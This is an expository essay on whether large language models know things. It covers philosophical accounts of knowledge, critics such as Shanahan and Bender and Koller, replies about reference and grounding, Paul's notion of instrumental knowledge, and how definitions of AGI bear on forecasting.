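# Whether large language models know things, and whether the question matters for judging progress toward AGI

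## What knowing requires, how a language model is made, and what AGI means

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large amount of text to predict how a passage continues. Chatbots such as ChatGPT consist of a language model with further training and some software around it. They answer questions on almost any subject, mostly correctly, but people disagree about whether a model that gives the right answer knows it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2022 survey in which about half of the specialists in language processing agreed that a model trained on text alone could understand language in some non-trivial sense. In forecasting, some people think the dispute bears on how close AI is to human-level general intelligence, while others think it is a distraction.

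If someone asks a chatbot for the capital of Austria and it correctly replies "Vienna", what would we add by saying that the chatbot knows the answer?

"Correct" describes a single reply, whereas saying that a chatbot "knows" something is normally a claim about whatever produced the reply. We expect a chatbot that knows the answer to give it again tomorrow or when the question is worded differently, to keep its answer even if the user insists on Salzburg, and to be able to use the fact in planning someone's visit to the Austrian parliament. Most people would accept this, but they disagree about whether "knows" also implies that the chatbot believes something about Austria.

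"Know" also has a weaker sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* uses an example from the philosopher John Hawthorne, in which someone asks how many students know that Vienna is the capital of Austria. The person asking may only want the number who would answer "Vienna", however they came by the answer. In this lightweight sense, "it knows" means little more than "it answered correctly", though the philosophers who accept such a sense take it to require a true belief.

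### Knowing that and knowing how

The Vienna case concerns propositional knowledge, which is knowing that something is the case. Know-how is the knowledge people have when they can play the piano or make a pie. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How*, the received view among philosophers follows Gilbert Ryle, who argued in *The Concept of Mind* (1949) that the two are distinct kinds of knowledge. His opponents, the intellectualists, hold that knowing how to do something amounts to knowing facts about it.

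A sceptic about language models who follows Ryle can grant that a chatbot knows how to answer geography questions and still deny that it knows any facts about geography. But for an intellectualist, granting that know-how already means granting some knowledge of facts.

### Justified true belief

In the traditional analysis of propositional knowledge, a person knows that *p* if and only if *p* is true, the person believes that *p*, and the person is justified in believing it.

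The truth condition is the simplest. Nobody knew that Hillary Clinton would win the 2016 election, however sure they were, because she lost. Belief here means outright belief, something close to being sure, so thinking *p* fairly likely is not enough. Justification is meant to exclude luck. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of William, who flips a coin and believes, on no particular basis, that it will land tails. If it does, his belief was true, but he did not know. The same goes for a program that picks European cities at random and happens to print "Vienna" when someone asks about Austria.

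A few philosophers have doubted that knowledge requires belief. Colin Radford (1966) imagined Albert, who thinks he knows no English history and takes his own answers for guesses. Yet Albert correctly gives 1603 as the year Queen Elizabeth died, and he gets most of the other questions right. Radford held that Albert knows the date without believing it, and later surveys suggest that many ordinary speakers react the same way. If Radford is right, showing that chatbots have no beliefs would not prove that they know nothing. Most philosophers, though, have kept the belief condition.

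The better-known problem is that the three conditions together are still not enough for knowledge. Gettier (1963) made the point with an example in *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The company president has told Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith concludes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. Unknown to Smith, he will get the job himself, and he too has ten coins in his pocket. His conclusion is true, he believes it, and he has good evidence for it. But it is true because of the coins in his own pocket, which he has never counted, so hardly anyone would say he knew it.

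The definition still fails if we add that the belief must not rest on a falsehood, as Smith's rests on the false claim that Jones will get the job. Suppose James sees what looks like a dog in a field. It is a perfect robot dog, but a real dog is hidden a few feet away. James is right that there is a dog in the field, and he didn't infer this from anything false, since he simply looked. But he was right only by luck. Philosophers have proposed many further conditions since 1963, and none has won general acceptance, so the definition of knowledge is unlikely to settle quickly whether chatbots know things.

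Reliabilism is the view that a belief is justified if the process that produced it usually yields true beliefs. Alvin Goldman gave the classic statement in 1979. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) explains that he left the required success rate vague, though it must be well above one half. In the standard objection, a man named Norman has a perfectly reliable power of clairvoyance but no evidence that he has it. One day this power leads him to believe that the President is in New York. Reliabilism seems to count his belief as justified, but many people feel that it is not.

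Norman resembles a chatbot that is reliably right about capitals but has no access to the reasons why. The chatbot easily meets the truth condition. Reliabilism makes the justification condition fairly easy to meet too, since anyone can measure how often a model's answers are right. But reliabilism still requires that the process produce a belief, and a count of correct answers doesn't by itself show that the chatbot has one.

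### How a language model is made

Developers make a language model in two stages. In pretraining, they take a neural network, a large web of simple computing units joined by numerical weights, and adjust those weights until the network predicts text well. The network works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token that might come next:

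P(token*ᵢ* | token₁, token₂, …, token*ᵢ*₋₁)

The usual penalty during training is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the token that came next. Suppose the training text reads "The capital of Austria is Vienna", and treat "Vienna" as one token. A network that gave it a probability of 0.9 gets a penalty of about 0.1, while one that gave it 0.01 gets a penalty of about 4.6. After each batch of text, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the penalty, and it repeats this over a corpus that often contains trillions of words.

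The penalty measures how well the model fits the text, not whether the text is right about Austria. Training therefore pushes the model to reproduce facts where the text is accurate and popular mistakes where the text repeats them. Much of the scepticism about models starts from this fact.

Pretraining yields a base model, which is good at continuing text but poor at following instructions. Given a question about Austria, it may well continue with more quiz questions instead of answering. Post-training makes the model usable. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes the usual steps. Developers first train the model on chosen examples of prompts and good responses, then on human rankings of its answers, so that it favours helpful and honest ones. The most advanced models are also trained to write out a chain of reasoning before they answer.

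Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the common argument that a model does nothing but predict the next token, since its training consists in predicting the next token. The argument overlooks post-training and treats the objective that shaped a system as a full description of it. Natural selection, by comparison, favoured animals that left more offspring, but it doesn't follow that all an animal ever does is reproduce. This criticism seems right, but it only removes a bad argument against knowledge in models, without providing a good one in favour. Experiments are still needed to find out what a trained model actually does.

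Post-training may also give some of a model's internal states the function of representing the world. In an argument summarised by Millière and Buckner, Mollo and Millière (2025) hold that training on human preferences retains these states because they contribute to factually accurate answers, and that this history gives them that function. On their account, training to predict text would not obviously do so. If they are right, a conclusion about the base model may not apply to the finished chatbot.

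### The bare model and the deployed system

Most people use a model only inside a program that van Duijn and colleagues call the harness. The harness is ordinary code that writes the prompts, calls tools such as a web search, keeps records, and runs the model repeatedly until the task is done. A bare model holds information in its weights, which are fixed when training ends, and in its context window, the text it is currently processing, which serves as a working memory. The harness adds files and logs that the system can read later.

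A language model without tools can only answer "Vienna" from its weights when asked for the capital of Austria. A deployed chatbot may instead run a search and copy the answer from a page. It's not obvious that the same verdict about knowledge applies to both. Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in 1998 that a notebook can count as part of its owner's memory if the owner reliably consults it. Anyone who accepts this has a reason to say that the whole system knows what is in its files. Someone who rejects it will say that the chatbot looked the answer up and didn't know it.

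Several arguments in the dispute apply to only one of the two. The objection that a model is trained only on text, and so has no contact with the things words stand for, applies best to a text-only bare model. Van Duijn and colleagues point out that an agent which deletes a file and then cannot open it gets some feedback from the world on its use of "delete". They add that this feedback mostly arrives as more text in the context window, and changes the weights only if developers train on it afterwards. Some failures occur only when a model relies on its weights. In work from 2024, models could name a celebrity's parent but often could not name the celebrity when given the parent, though they reversed such facts without difficulty when the facts were in the context window.

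### Competence and performance

The reply "Vienna" is performance, while the claim that the chatbot knows is closer to a claim about competence. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, define performance as how closely a system's behaviour matches some standard of success on a task, and competence as its computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. Performance doesn't always reflect competence. A student can pass an exam by cheating, and a competent student can panic and fail.

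English grammar supplies an example of each error for language models. Suppose a tester wants to find out whether a model can make verbs agree with their subjects, and uses sentences like "The keys to the cabinets are". A model could get every one right by matching the verb to the nearest noun, which is a shortcut and not the rule. "The keys to the cabinet" exposes the trick, because the nearest noun is now singular and the subject still plural. (Modern models generally do well on the harder version.)

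Hu and Frank (2024) found the opposite error when they tested the same skill in two ways. In one test, they showed models "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied" and asked them to answer 1 or 2 for the better sentence. In the other, they asked no question and compared the probabilities that the model gave to the two sentences. Comparing probabilities often gave better results, so some models were failing at answering questions about grammar, which is a separate skill from tracking subject-verb agreement.

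Millière and Rathkopf complain that when researchers apply the distinction to models, they almost always do so to explain away successes. The complaint is fair, and it applies to enthusiasts and sceptics alike. A model's answer about Austria is weak evidence of what it knows if the answer is right but the question appeared often in the training data, or if the answer is wrong because of the question's wording.

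### What AGI means

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is roughly an AI system with human-level ability across most cognitive tasks. Exact definitions differ. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, argues that they measure different quantities, so more evidence about AI systems won't necessarily reconcile them.

Some definitions of AGI are based on what a system can do. OpenAI's charter defines it as outperforming humans at most economically valuable work. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists this definition alongside "high-level machine intelligence", a term from expert surveys for systems that can do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. Capability scales, which grade systems by how well and how widely they perform, are also in this group.

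Other definitions depend on how a system achieves its results. François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI puzzle tests, defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. By this definition, two systems with equal scores can differ in intelligence if one needed far more practice.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) falls somewhere in between. It defines AGI as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and tests ten mental abilities separately because a system might get through broad tasks by compensating for an ability it lacks. General knowledge makes up a tenth of the score, and a system earns those marks by answering questions correctly. So even a definition modelled on human psychology uses "knowledge" in something close to the lightweight sense.

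If AGI is defined by the work a system can do, a system could qualify whether or not it knows anything in the stronger sense. A lack of knowledge would then matter to a forecaster only if it prevented systems from doing some of that work, or at least delayed when they could do it.

### Five positions

People who have taken a side on these questions hold, broadly, one of five views.

- Language models know nothing, because they reproduce patterns in text without any grasp of what the text is about.
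- Models know in a limited sense of their own, which consists in succeeding reliably at a task by predicting text and falls short of the knowledge people have of the world.
- Models know and believe things in the ordinary sense of those words, and the everyday grounds for saying so about people apply to them as well.
- Capability should decide the matter, so that what a system can reliably do is the thing to measure and whether it "really" knows is not a further test it has to pass.
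- Arguing over the word is no help in forecasting general intelligence, because two people can agree on everything a system does now and will do next year and still disagree about whether to call it knowledge.

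## The view that language models know nothing

People who deny that language models know anything usually accept that the models' answers are often right. They think the models lack something that knowledge requires, but they disagree about what. Some say models lack contact with the world, some say they lack meaning, and others hold that a model is not the kind of thing that could know. The disagreement matters for forecasting because better systems might have some of these things and not others.

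### The next word and the fact

In *Talking About Large Language Models*, Shanahan (2022) imagines that Alice asks her friend Bob which country is south of Rwanda. Bob says he thinks it's Burundi. He is often wrong about this sort of thing, so she also asks BOT, a simple question-answering program built on a language model, and gets the same answer. Alice could reasonably say that Bob and BOT both knew, but Shanahan asks whether they knew in the same sense.

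When Bob answers Alice, he understands that a person is asking and that his reply will affect what she believes. If she doubts him, he can look it up, ask someone better informed or argue the point with her. BOT is built on a model that only continues text, so its developers put hidden text ahead of Alice's question, describing a conversation with a knowledgeable AI agent and giving a few sample exchanges. The model continues this script, and in the most likely continuation the agent answers "Burundi". In Shanahan's view, Alice has really asked the model which words tend to come next, given the statistics of published English.

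A language model performs the same operation on every prompt, even when the continuations differ in ways that matter to the reader. If someone types "The first person to walk on the Moon was", the right continuation states a fact about the world. If the prompt is about where Frodo went after the destruction of the ring, the right continuation states a fact about a novel. After "Twinkle twinkle", the right continuation is "little star", which doesn't state anything.

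Shanahan's main charge is that even if a model knows which words tend to follow which, this is not knowledge of geography. Knowing that "Burundi" is likely to come after "The country to the south of Rwanda is" differs from knowing that Burundi is south of Rwanda, and confusing the two is a category mistake, which means treating one kind of thing as another. He uses a nursery rhyme to test the distinction. Someone can know that "little" comes after "Twinkle, twinkle", but nobody can know *that twinkle twinkle little*, because there is no such fact.

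This shows that knowing the words is different from knowing the fact, but it doesn't rule out a system knowing both. A geography teacher does, and a model might reliably predict "Burundi" because it stores where Burundi is.

Shanahan accepts that a model "encodes" or "contains" knowledge, including everyday knowledge that no encyclopedia records. But an encyclopedia also contains the fact about Burundi, and Alice would be speaking figuratively if she said that Wikipedia knew it. Neither an encyclopedia nor a bare model can check its words against the world, so he concludes that no mechanism inside a model can be sensitive to whether a sentence is true.

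That conclusion seems too quick. Researchers can test whether a model's internal states differ between true and false sentences, and saying "whatever they are" assumes the result in advance. The encyclopedia comparison is also a little strained. An encyclopedia can't answer a question its editors never thought of, but Millière and Buckner cite work showing that models produce text found nowhere in their training data and can memorise only a limited amount of that data.

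All of this applies to the bare model, which Shanahan distinguishes from the system around it. He thinks it is a category mistake to ascribe beliefs to the bare model. He thinks it at least makes sense to ask whether the whole system has beliefs, although he still answers no for one as simple as BOT. To have beliefs about the world, a system would need to be able to revise them in light of evidence from the world. A program that regularly consults trustworthy websites comes closer. One that processes images might too, though it could say "dog" because it has detected the kennel instead of the dog.

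Some readers took the paper to mean that a chatbot is *just* a next-token predictor and therefore can't have beliefs. Shanahan (2024) rejected that reading in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* and regretted some of his phrasing. He explained that he was writing about how to use words and was making no metaphysical claim about what models are. For him, the word "belief" applies most naturally to somebody who can go and find something out. A person can walk over to a pot, check whether it is full of water and report back, but a simple chatbot can't. Systems that take in images, fetch web pages, run code or control a robot come closer to this by degrees, and the closer they come, the less caution the word requires. Shanahan is sceptical about bare models and simple chatbots, but he never claimed that no system built on a language model could have beliefs.

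Millière and Buckner say that anyone who argues that a model knows nothing *because* it only predicts words commits the redescription fallacy. In 2022, Shanahan had already offered an answer to the part of this charge that concerns post-training. He imagines a divisive politician called Boris Frump. A raw model might complete "Boris Frump is a" with high praise or with an obscenity, while a model trained on human ratings will produce something bland, such as "a well-known politician". On his account, the question put to the model changes only slightly, from which words are likely to which likely words the raters would approve of. He adds that an astronomical number of raters could in theory produce a comparable model from nothing, by rewarding random strings whenever they began to make sense, so the finished product matters more than the process that led to it.

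This answers the point about post-training reasonably well, but it strengthens the other half of the charge, that a training objective doesn't fully describe the trained system. If the finished system is what counts, someone has to look inside it, and researchers who do so find things that aren't specified in the objective. Next-token prediction, for example, involves no explicit rule about singular and plural. Yet in a 2022 experiment that Millière and Buckner describe, researchers erased the information about grammatical number from a model's internal activations, and the model got worse at making verbs agree with their subjects, so it had been using that information. This doesn't show that any model knows where Burundi is. But it does show that "it predicts the next word" doesn't explain how the model makes its predictions, which is largely what the dispute is about.

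Shanahan's point about checking still holds, though it is hard to square with some human cases. Someone who learned about Burundi at school and is now confined to bed without a map still knows where it is. Shanahan could reply that this person, unlike BOT, grew up among people who settle questions by looking. Even so, a chatbot does some of what he asks for if it can run a search, find that its first answer was wrong and correct it. By his own account, it is then less misleading to talk about the chatbot's beliefs.

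### Form without meaning

Shanahan took no stand on whether a model's words mean anything. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, had argued two years earlier that a model trained only on text has no way to learn what words mean. (NLU stands for natural language understanding.)

By "form" they mean anything observable about language, such as marks on a page or bytes in a file. They define meaning as a relation between forms and what people use them to get across:

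M ⊆ E × I

Here E is the set of expressions and I the set of communicative intents, so M consists of pairs (*e*, *i*). One pair might match the words "Open the window!" with a speaker's wish that somebody open a particular window. Understanding an expression means getting from *e* to *i*. A text corpus contains only the *e* in each pair. Bender and Koller conclude that a system trained only on text cannot learn M, however much text it is given.

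Their thought experiment has two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands and exchanging messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. O knows no English, but it is very good at spotting statistical patterns, and in time it can predict how B will reply to almost anything A types. Then it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

O handles small talk well, since a chatty reply need only fit with what came before. Next, A invents a coconut catapult, sends B instructions for building one and asks how it went. O has never seen a coconut or a rope and doesn't know what those words refer to. It can only repeat something B said in similar-looking exchanges, such as "Cool idea, great job!" A may well accept this, but only because she supplies the meaning herself. Finally, a bear chases A, who has a couple of sticks and begs for help making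 a weapon. O can only offer more of B's past replies, which are no use to her.

Bender and Koller also give a simpler example. Suppose developers train a model on all the well-formed Java code on a public website, without ever showing it what any program does when it runs, and then ask it to run a program and give the output. Bender and Koller agree that this test is ridiculous, and say that is their point. Someone who has learned what Java means can work out what a Java program does, but the training data left out that meaning.

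In its strict form, the argument doesn't clearly apply to the chatbots people use. Bender and Koller exempt models whose training data pairs text with something more, such as photographs or labelled answers to reading-comprehension questions. They also concede that real collections of code contain unit tests, which state the output a program should give for a certain input, and that a suitably equipped learner could get some meaning from those tests. Post-training on human ratings arguably qualifies a model for the same exemption, because the ratings carry information about what people wanted when they made a request.

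One group of replies denies that words need the kind of contact with things that the octopus lacks. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, compare two ways of producing the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". In one, ants happen to crawl into that pattern in the sand. In the other, a student called Luke texts it. The sentence is false, because the proof was Kurt Gödel's. Luke got the idea from one mistaken line in an article, which is all he has ever read about Peano. Unlike the ants, he has still said something about Peano, even though it is false.

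According to externalism, a theory of reference developed by the philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam, Luke's use of "Peano" refers to Peano because of the name's history. Luke picked it up from people who had picked it up from others, in a chain that leads back to Peano. Neither experience nor accurate belief can make the connection, because Luke has never met Peano and his only substantial belief about him is wrong. Similarly, someone who can't tell an elm from a beech can still use "elm" to refer to elms.

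The text that goes into a language model has this sort of history too. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that a model's "Peano" therefore refers to Peano if the model counts as part of the community that uses the name. They leave open whether it does. They also describe a man called Izzy, who has lived in a sensory deprivation chamber since birth and whose only link to the outside is a screen of text that he gradually learns to use. Most people would presumably accept that Izzy can still refer to Peano.

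But perhaps Izzy and Luke have an intention that a model lacks. Kripke held that a person who picks up a name from someone else must intend to use it for whatever that speaker used it for. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) argues against Mandelkern and Linzen that a speaker can intend to refer to a thing while knowing nothing about its nature, so cases like Luke's don't show that reference is possible without intentions. Mandelkern and Linzen grant that some lightweight, implicit intention may be necessary, and leave open whether models can have one.

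Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, require less for text to have meaning. They hold that a new inscription can get its meaning from an old one through a suitable causal chain, as a photocopy does from the original. The output of a crude program that just reproduces long runs of words from its training text can get its meaning in the same way.

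The photocopier example makes the reply more plausible but also shows how little it establishes, since nobody thinks a photocopier knows what is on the page. Mandelkern and Linzen acknowledge that arguing a model's words may *bear* a relation to things in the world is different from arguing that a model can *learn* that relation, which Bender and Koller deny. Both pairs could be right, because the word "Burundi" in a chatbot's answer might refer to Burundi even if the chatbot has no grasp of what Burundi is.

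In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) ask whether a model's internal states can be about the world. They point out that most people have never been near enriched uranium, yet their thoughts about it are still about uranium because they learned of it from others. A model trained on human writing would be connected to uranium in the same way. They also argue that post-training gives internal states the function of helping the model answer accurately, which adds a standard of correctness. A base model fails only when it predicts text badly, but a model trained to give true answers also fails if it puts Burundi north of Rwanda, no matter how often its training text made that mistake.

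They answer the octopus thought experiment with another, in which implants record everything millions of people see, hear and do over a lifetime, and a model is trained to predict the next few seconds of these recordings. The model's data would be far richer than any text, but it would have no more direct access to the world than the octopus, because it too would learn only from records of people's dealings with things. If so, text also conveys something about the world, though less than the recordings do.

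There is some evidence that text carries information about the world outside it. In a 2022 experiment that Coelho Mollo and Millière discuss, researchers gave the language model GPT-3 a few colour words with the numerical codes that define those colours on a screen, and asked for the codes of other colours. It did well, which suggests that the relations between colour words in text resemble those between the colours themselves. Coelho Mollo and Millière don't think such a resemblance is enough for reference. But it does give some reason to doubt Bender and Koller's claim that the quantity of text is irrelevant, since an octopus that had access to most of what people have written about coconuts, ropes and catapults would be much better placed than their octopus, O.

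Coelho Mollo and Millière's reply removes an obstacle to the claim that models know things, but they expressly decline to make that claim. They say that states grounded in the world are probably not enough for knowledge on their own.

### Maps, traffic lights and causes

Someone could accept all of this about words and still say that a model is the wrong sort of thing to have knowledge. Goddu, Noë and Thompson (2024) argue this in a short letter, *LLMs don't know anything*. They were replying to Ilker Yildirim and L. A. Paul's proposal that models have "instrumental knowledge", meaning that they succeed at tasks by predicting text.

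Goddu and colleagues class language models as tools, like maps and abacuses. A map does not know the way home, they write, and an abacus is not clever at arithmetic. It would be just as odd to call the map ignorant. The knowledge belongs to the people who make and use the map. In their view, a language model performs our tasks and has none of its own, and its answers count as true or relevant only by our standards.

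Their other argument concerns causes. Suppose you see green, yellow and red lights appear on a wall in that order, again and again. You can soon predict that green will follow red, but you may have no idea what produces the lights or what would change them. They come from a traffic light outside and would not appear without it.

It helps to ask what would happen if you drew the curtain. If the colours come from the traffic light, they will vanish. If they come from a lamp inside the room that runs through the same cycle, drawing the curtain will make no difference. Both explanations fit everything you have seen so far, and both predict green. Judea Pearl, whose work on causation the letter cites, would write the difference like this:

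P(green next | colours so far)

P(green next | colours so far, *do*(draw the curtain))

The "do" marks an action rather than an observation. By watching the wall, you can estimate the probability on the first line as precisely as you like and still learn nothing about the probability on the second. Goddu and colleagues hold that prediction from observations, however many, cannot supply the notion of making something happen. They say humans develop that notion from experience of their own and other people's goal-directed actions.

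This is correct about the lights on the wall but less convincing about text, because people write down what they do and what happens next. A corpus contains many sentences saying that someone drew the curtain and the lights went out. A model trained on these learns from records of other people's interventions, and the letter itself acknowledges that other people's actions help humans learn about causes. Reading about an experiment may well teach less than doing one, but it still provides information about interventions that watching the wall does not.

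A more direct reply is that many systems now do more than predict. A coding agent changes a line, runs the program, sees the test fail, forms another guess about the bug and tries again. Systems of this kind now run experiments as well. Goddu and colleagues say that instrumental knowledge, in the proper sense, comes from appreciating how outcomes depend on one's actions. Their example is operant conditioning, in which an animal learns from the results of what it does. Reinforcement learning, which developers use in post-training, works in much the same way. The system tries something and becomes more or less likely to do it again depending on whether it gets a reward. By the letter's own standard, then, some current systems seem to have some claim to instrumental knowledge, or at least experiments should decide whether they have it.

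Defenders of this view could still argue that a language model is not an agent, so nothing it produces is an action. Philosophers who have looked at this closely are less categorical. Millière and Buckner report Patrick Butlin's proposal that a system is an agent if it can learn to select outputs because they help to achieve a goal over several steps. Many systems built on language models arguably meet this standard. Leonard Dung treats agency as a matter of degree along several dimensions. He rates language models low on autonomy, since they wait for a prompt, but higher on directedness towards goals. Millière and Buckner themselves think that these systems still have very limited agency.

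It also isn't clear that having no tasks of one's own rules out knowledge. An accountant who spends all day on other people's tax returns knows a lot about tax. She also has a life, with needs and purposes of her own, and Goddu and colleagues think this is what matters, because humans learn by making the differences they need to make as living, social creatures. That position is coherent, but it makes knowledge depend on being something like an organism, and the examples of the map and the abacus don't establish that. Both are inert as well as tools, so we can't tell which of the two explains why they know nothing. A satnav is a better test, since it detects a wrong turn and finds a new route. People say that it knows the way, although most of them would probably take it back if pressed.

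### Answers without judgement

*Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc, 2025) focuses on how a model's answers affect the person who reads them. It coins the term "Epistemia" for a condition in which plausible language takes the place of forming and testing beliefs. Search engines used to return a list of documents for the reader to judge, whereas a chatbot returns one fluent answer, which gives the reader the feeling of knowing without the work of judging sources.

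The danger they describe has a basis in psychology, since people tend to treat fluency and confidence as signs of accuracy. In a classic mock-trial study, jurors found the more confident witnesses more credible. This shortcut is usually sensible with other people, but a language model can be fluent and confident about anything.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues divide human judgement into seven stages and find a "fault line" between people and models at each: grounding, parsing, experience, motivation, causality, metacognition and value. For example, a person starts from a perceived situation, while a model starts from a string of tokens and so may take a spoken threat like "say that again and see what happens" for a neutral remark. At the stage of metacognition, or keeping track of one's own thinking, a person can notice doubt and decline to judge. They say that a model can only produce more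 text, and that when it writes "I'm not sure" it is not reporting any internal signal.

They also describe text generation as a random walk from one token to the next. They infer that nothing in the process is aimed at truth, because true and false continuations come from the same probability distribution.

The description is accurate, but the inference doesn't follow. The description fits anything that produces words one at a time, including a careful historian whose next word an observer can predict only with some probability. It doesn't specify how the system arrives at the probabilities. If the system consulted an accurate internal record of the facts, the process would still be a random walk by this definition, and "Burundi" would still get its high probability because Burundi is south of Rwanda. This is the redescription fallacy again, in more technical terms. The claims about metacognition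 and causal reasoning differ because experiments can provide evidence about them, and they may be true of only some models.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues maintain that Epistemia persists even when a system is accurate, and that neither scale nor added tools such as document retrieval will cure it. They may be right that people are losing the habit of checking, but a reader's failure to evaluate an answer is no evidence about whether its source knows it. A patient who accepts a doctor's diagnosis without question also skips the work of judging, and nobody concludes from this that the doctor is ignorant.

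*Beyond Epistemia* (2026) makes a related correction. It accepts that the danger is real but says it lies in the separation between generated text and the human practices of interpretation and verification that could give the text authority. Its main question is not whether better technology might turn the system itself into a genuine interpreter of signs. This seems the better way to put the worry, and someone could hold it while still thinking that models know a great deal.

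### What greater capability would change

Most of Shanahan's objection, as he more or less says himself, would not apply to a system that hardly ever got a fact wrong, ran its own experiments and revised its claims when the results were unexpected. He might still hesitate to use the word "belief" if the system's way of life were very unlike ours, but his reasons would be weaker than they were for BOT.

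Bender and Koller's principle covers only systems trained on bare text, so this system would leave it intact if its developers had used anything else. Bender and Koller predict that a system trained only on form would fail a sufficiently sensitive test, so a text-only system that passed every test anyone could devise would be evidence against them. A system that reliably worked out what would happen if someone drew the curtain would similarly weaken the traffic-light argument, because it would be hard to say that such a system had no grasp of causes.

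No improvement in language models would refute two of the claims. Goddu and colleagues hold that even the best models do not become what people use them to model, so a language model that did its job perfectly would still be a tool. The other claim concerns epistemia, whose definition doesn't depend on how often the system is wrong.

If a system could do everything a human expert does and still count as a mere tool, then calling today's systems mere tools gives no reason to expect that they will fall short of the expert. Useful forecasts of what AI systems will be able to do rely on arguments that could turn out to be wrong. The claim that these systems are mere tools might still matter for other purposes, such as deciding who is responsible for a bad answer.

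## The view that models know in a limited sense of their own

In *From task structures to world models*, Yildirim and Paul (2023) proposed that language models know things, but only in a restricted sense. They called this "instrumental knowledge" and contrasted it with the "worldly" knowledge that people have. Goddu and colleagues wrote their letter in response to this proposal. In *What Does a Large Language Model Know?*, a lecture to neuroscientists, Paul (2024) suggested that a model has a certain type of mind and a matching type of knowledge. She developed the account further in the *Journal of Neuroscience* in January 2026.

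### From ants to next-token prediction

Paul starts from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker's formula that knowledge is having information and being able to use it to guide action. The formula doesn't mention language, reasons or awareness, so it can apply to quite simple creatures, such as Paul's examples of worms, ants and rats. A desert ant that has wandered in search of food heads straight back to its nest, because it keeps track of the directions and distances it has walked. It couldn't defend its route, but it is natural to say that it knows the way. The map that Goddu and colleagues mention also contains information about the way home, but it can't use that information to guide action.

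Some know-how is knowing how to use an instrument. Paul's example is a television remote, which most people can use to change the channel, though few could explain how the signal reaches the set. Paul treats language as an instrument too, since people use words to get things done. For a language model, the instrument is next-token prediction, which it uses to summarise a report or answer a question.

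Yildirim and Paul explain how prediction could serve so many purposes. Internet text contains many examples of tasks that nobody labelled as tasks. The abbreviation "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read") usually comes before a summary, and a sentence in French next to one in English may be its translation. A network that picks up on these signs will predict the next word better than one that doesn't. Yildirim and Paul suggest that a trained model works out from the prompt which task it faces and predicts accordingly. For a question about which of two things is easier, they write the prediction roughly like this:

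P(next word | input, language patterns, compare how plausible the two phrases are)

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people talk about AI, describes instrumental knowledge as statistical connections that allow useful predictions. This description leaves out the model's inference about the task, the reason Yildirim and Paul think models have more than a command of grammar and word patterns.

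### A garden in Okayama

Suppose someone asks a chatbot where Koraku-en Garden is, and it correctly answers "Okayama, Japan." Paul uses this example to show that a model can meet three conditions based on the traditional analysis of knowledge.

The truth condition is the usual one, and it is met because the garden is in Okayama. Paul requires an instrumental belief instead of an ordinary one. This must be less than a belief about a place, because the model isn't supposed to need any grasp of the place. It is probably best understood as a stored state that leads the model to produce "Okayama" when the task calls for it. Justification comes from reliable success at the task, so a lucky guess doesn't count.

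This is a form of reliabilism, so the objection about Norman the clairvoyant applies here too. *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (2025) similarly argues that models have a kind of "animal" knowledge but not reflective knowledge, because they have no access to the reasons their knowledge is well founded. It adds that their reliability depends on the people who originally checked the facts, so a model trained on careless text will repeat that text's errors.

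A thermostat seems to satisfy Stalnaker's formula, since it registers the temperature and turns on the heating, but Paul holds that it falls short of knowledge. Yildirim and Paul define instrumental knowledge as requiring the ability to perform tasks across a wide range of domains and to infer the task from the input. A thermostat doesn't qualify because it has only one task and doesn't have to infer what it is. This is a sensible place to draw a line, although the definition doesn't specify how wide the range must be, and many devices fall between a thermostat and a chatbot.

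Worldly knowledge requires states that the outside world has caused and that fit it. In the 2023 version, a person has worldly knowledge of a fact only if they grasp it using a world model, an internal representation that preserves the structure of some part of the world. Someone who has only read about the garden Koraku-en can still have this kind of knowledge, because they know what gardens and cities are and can work out that seeing it will involve a trip to Okayama.

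Yildirim and Paul illustrate the difference with a question about balancing. Most people can tell that it is easier to balance a ball on a box than a box on a ball, because they can imagine how the objects would move. GPT-4 answered this question correctly in all ten attempts. But when Yildirim and Paul asked about a sphere and a cube instead, it said in eight of ten attempts that balancing the cube on the sphere was easier. A system that imagined the objects should have had no trouble with the change of words. Yildirim and Paul suggest that GPT-4 may instead have been comparing how plausible the phrases sounded, which works less well for phrases that are rare in text. GPT-4 is far behind current models, so the result is more useful as an illustration than as a guide to what models get wrong now.

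### Why Paul wants two kinds of knowledge

According to interpretationism, a system has beliefs if attributing beliefs to it best explains its behaviour. Paul rejects the pure form of this view as too coarse. A gardener at Koraku-en and a chatbot may give a visitor identical directions, and attributing beliefs to each may explain their answers equally well. An interpretationist who looks only at those answers cannot distinguish knowledge that draws on a model of the garden from knowledge that consists in predicting text successfully.

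Paul's solution is an example of conceptual engineering, in which philosophers design or revise a concept instead of analysing the one people already use. Yildirim and Paul thought the arrival of language models might require a revolution in what people take knowledge to involve. An engineered concept should be judged by whether it helps, so it can't be refuted just by pointing out that ordinary speakers don't use the word that way.

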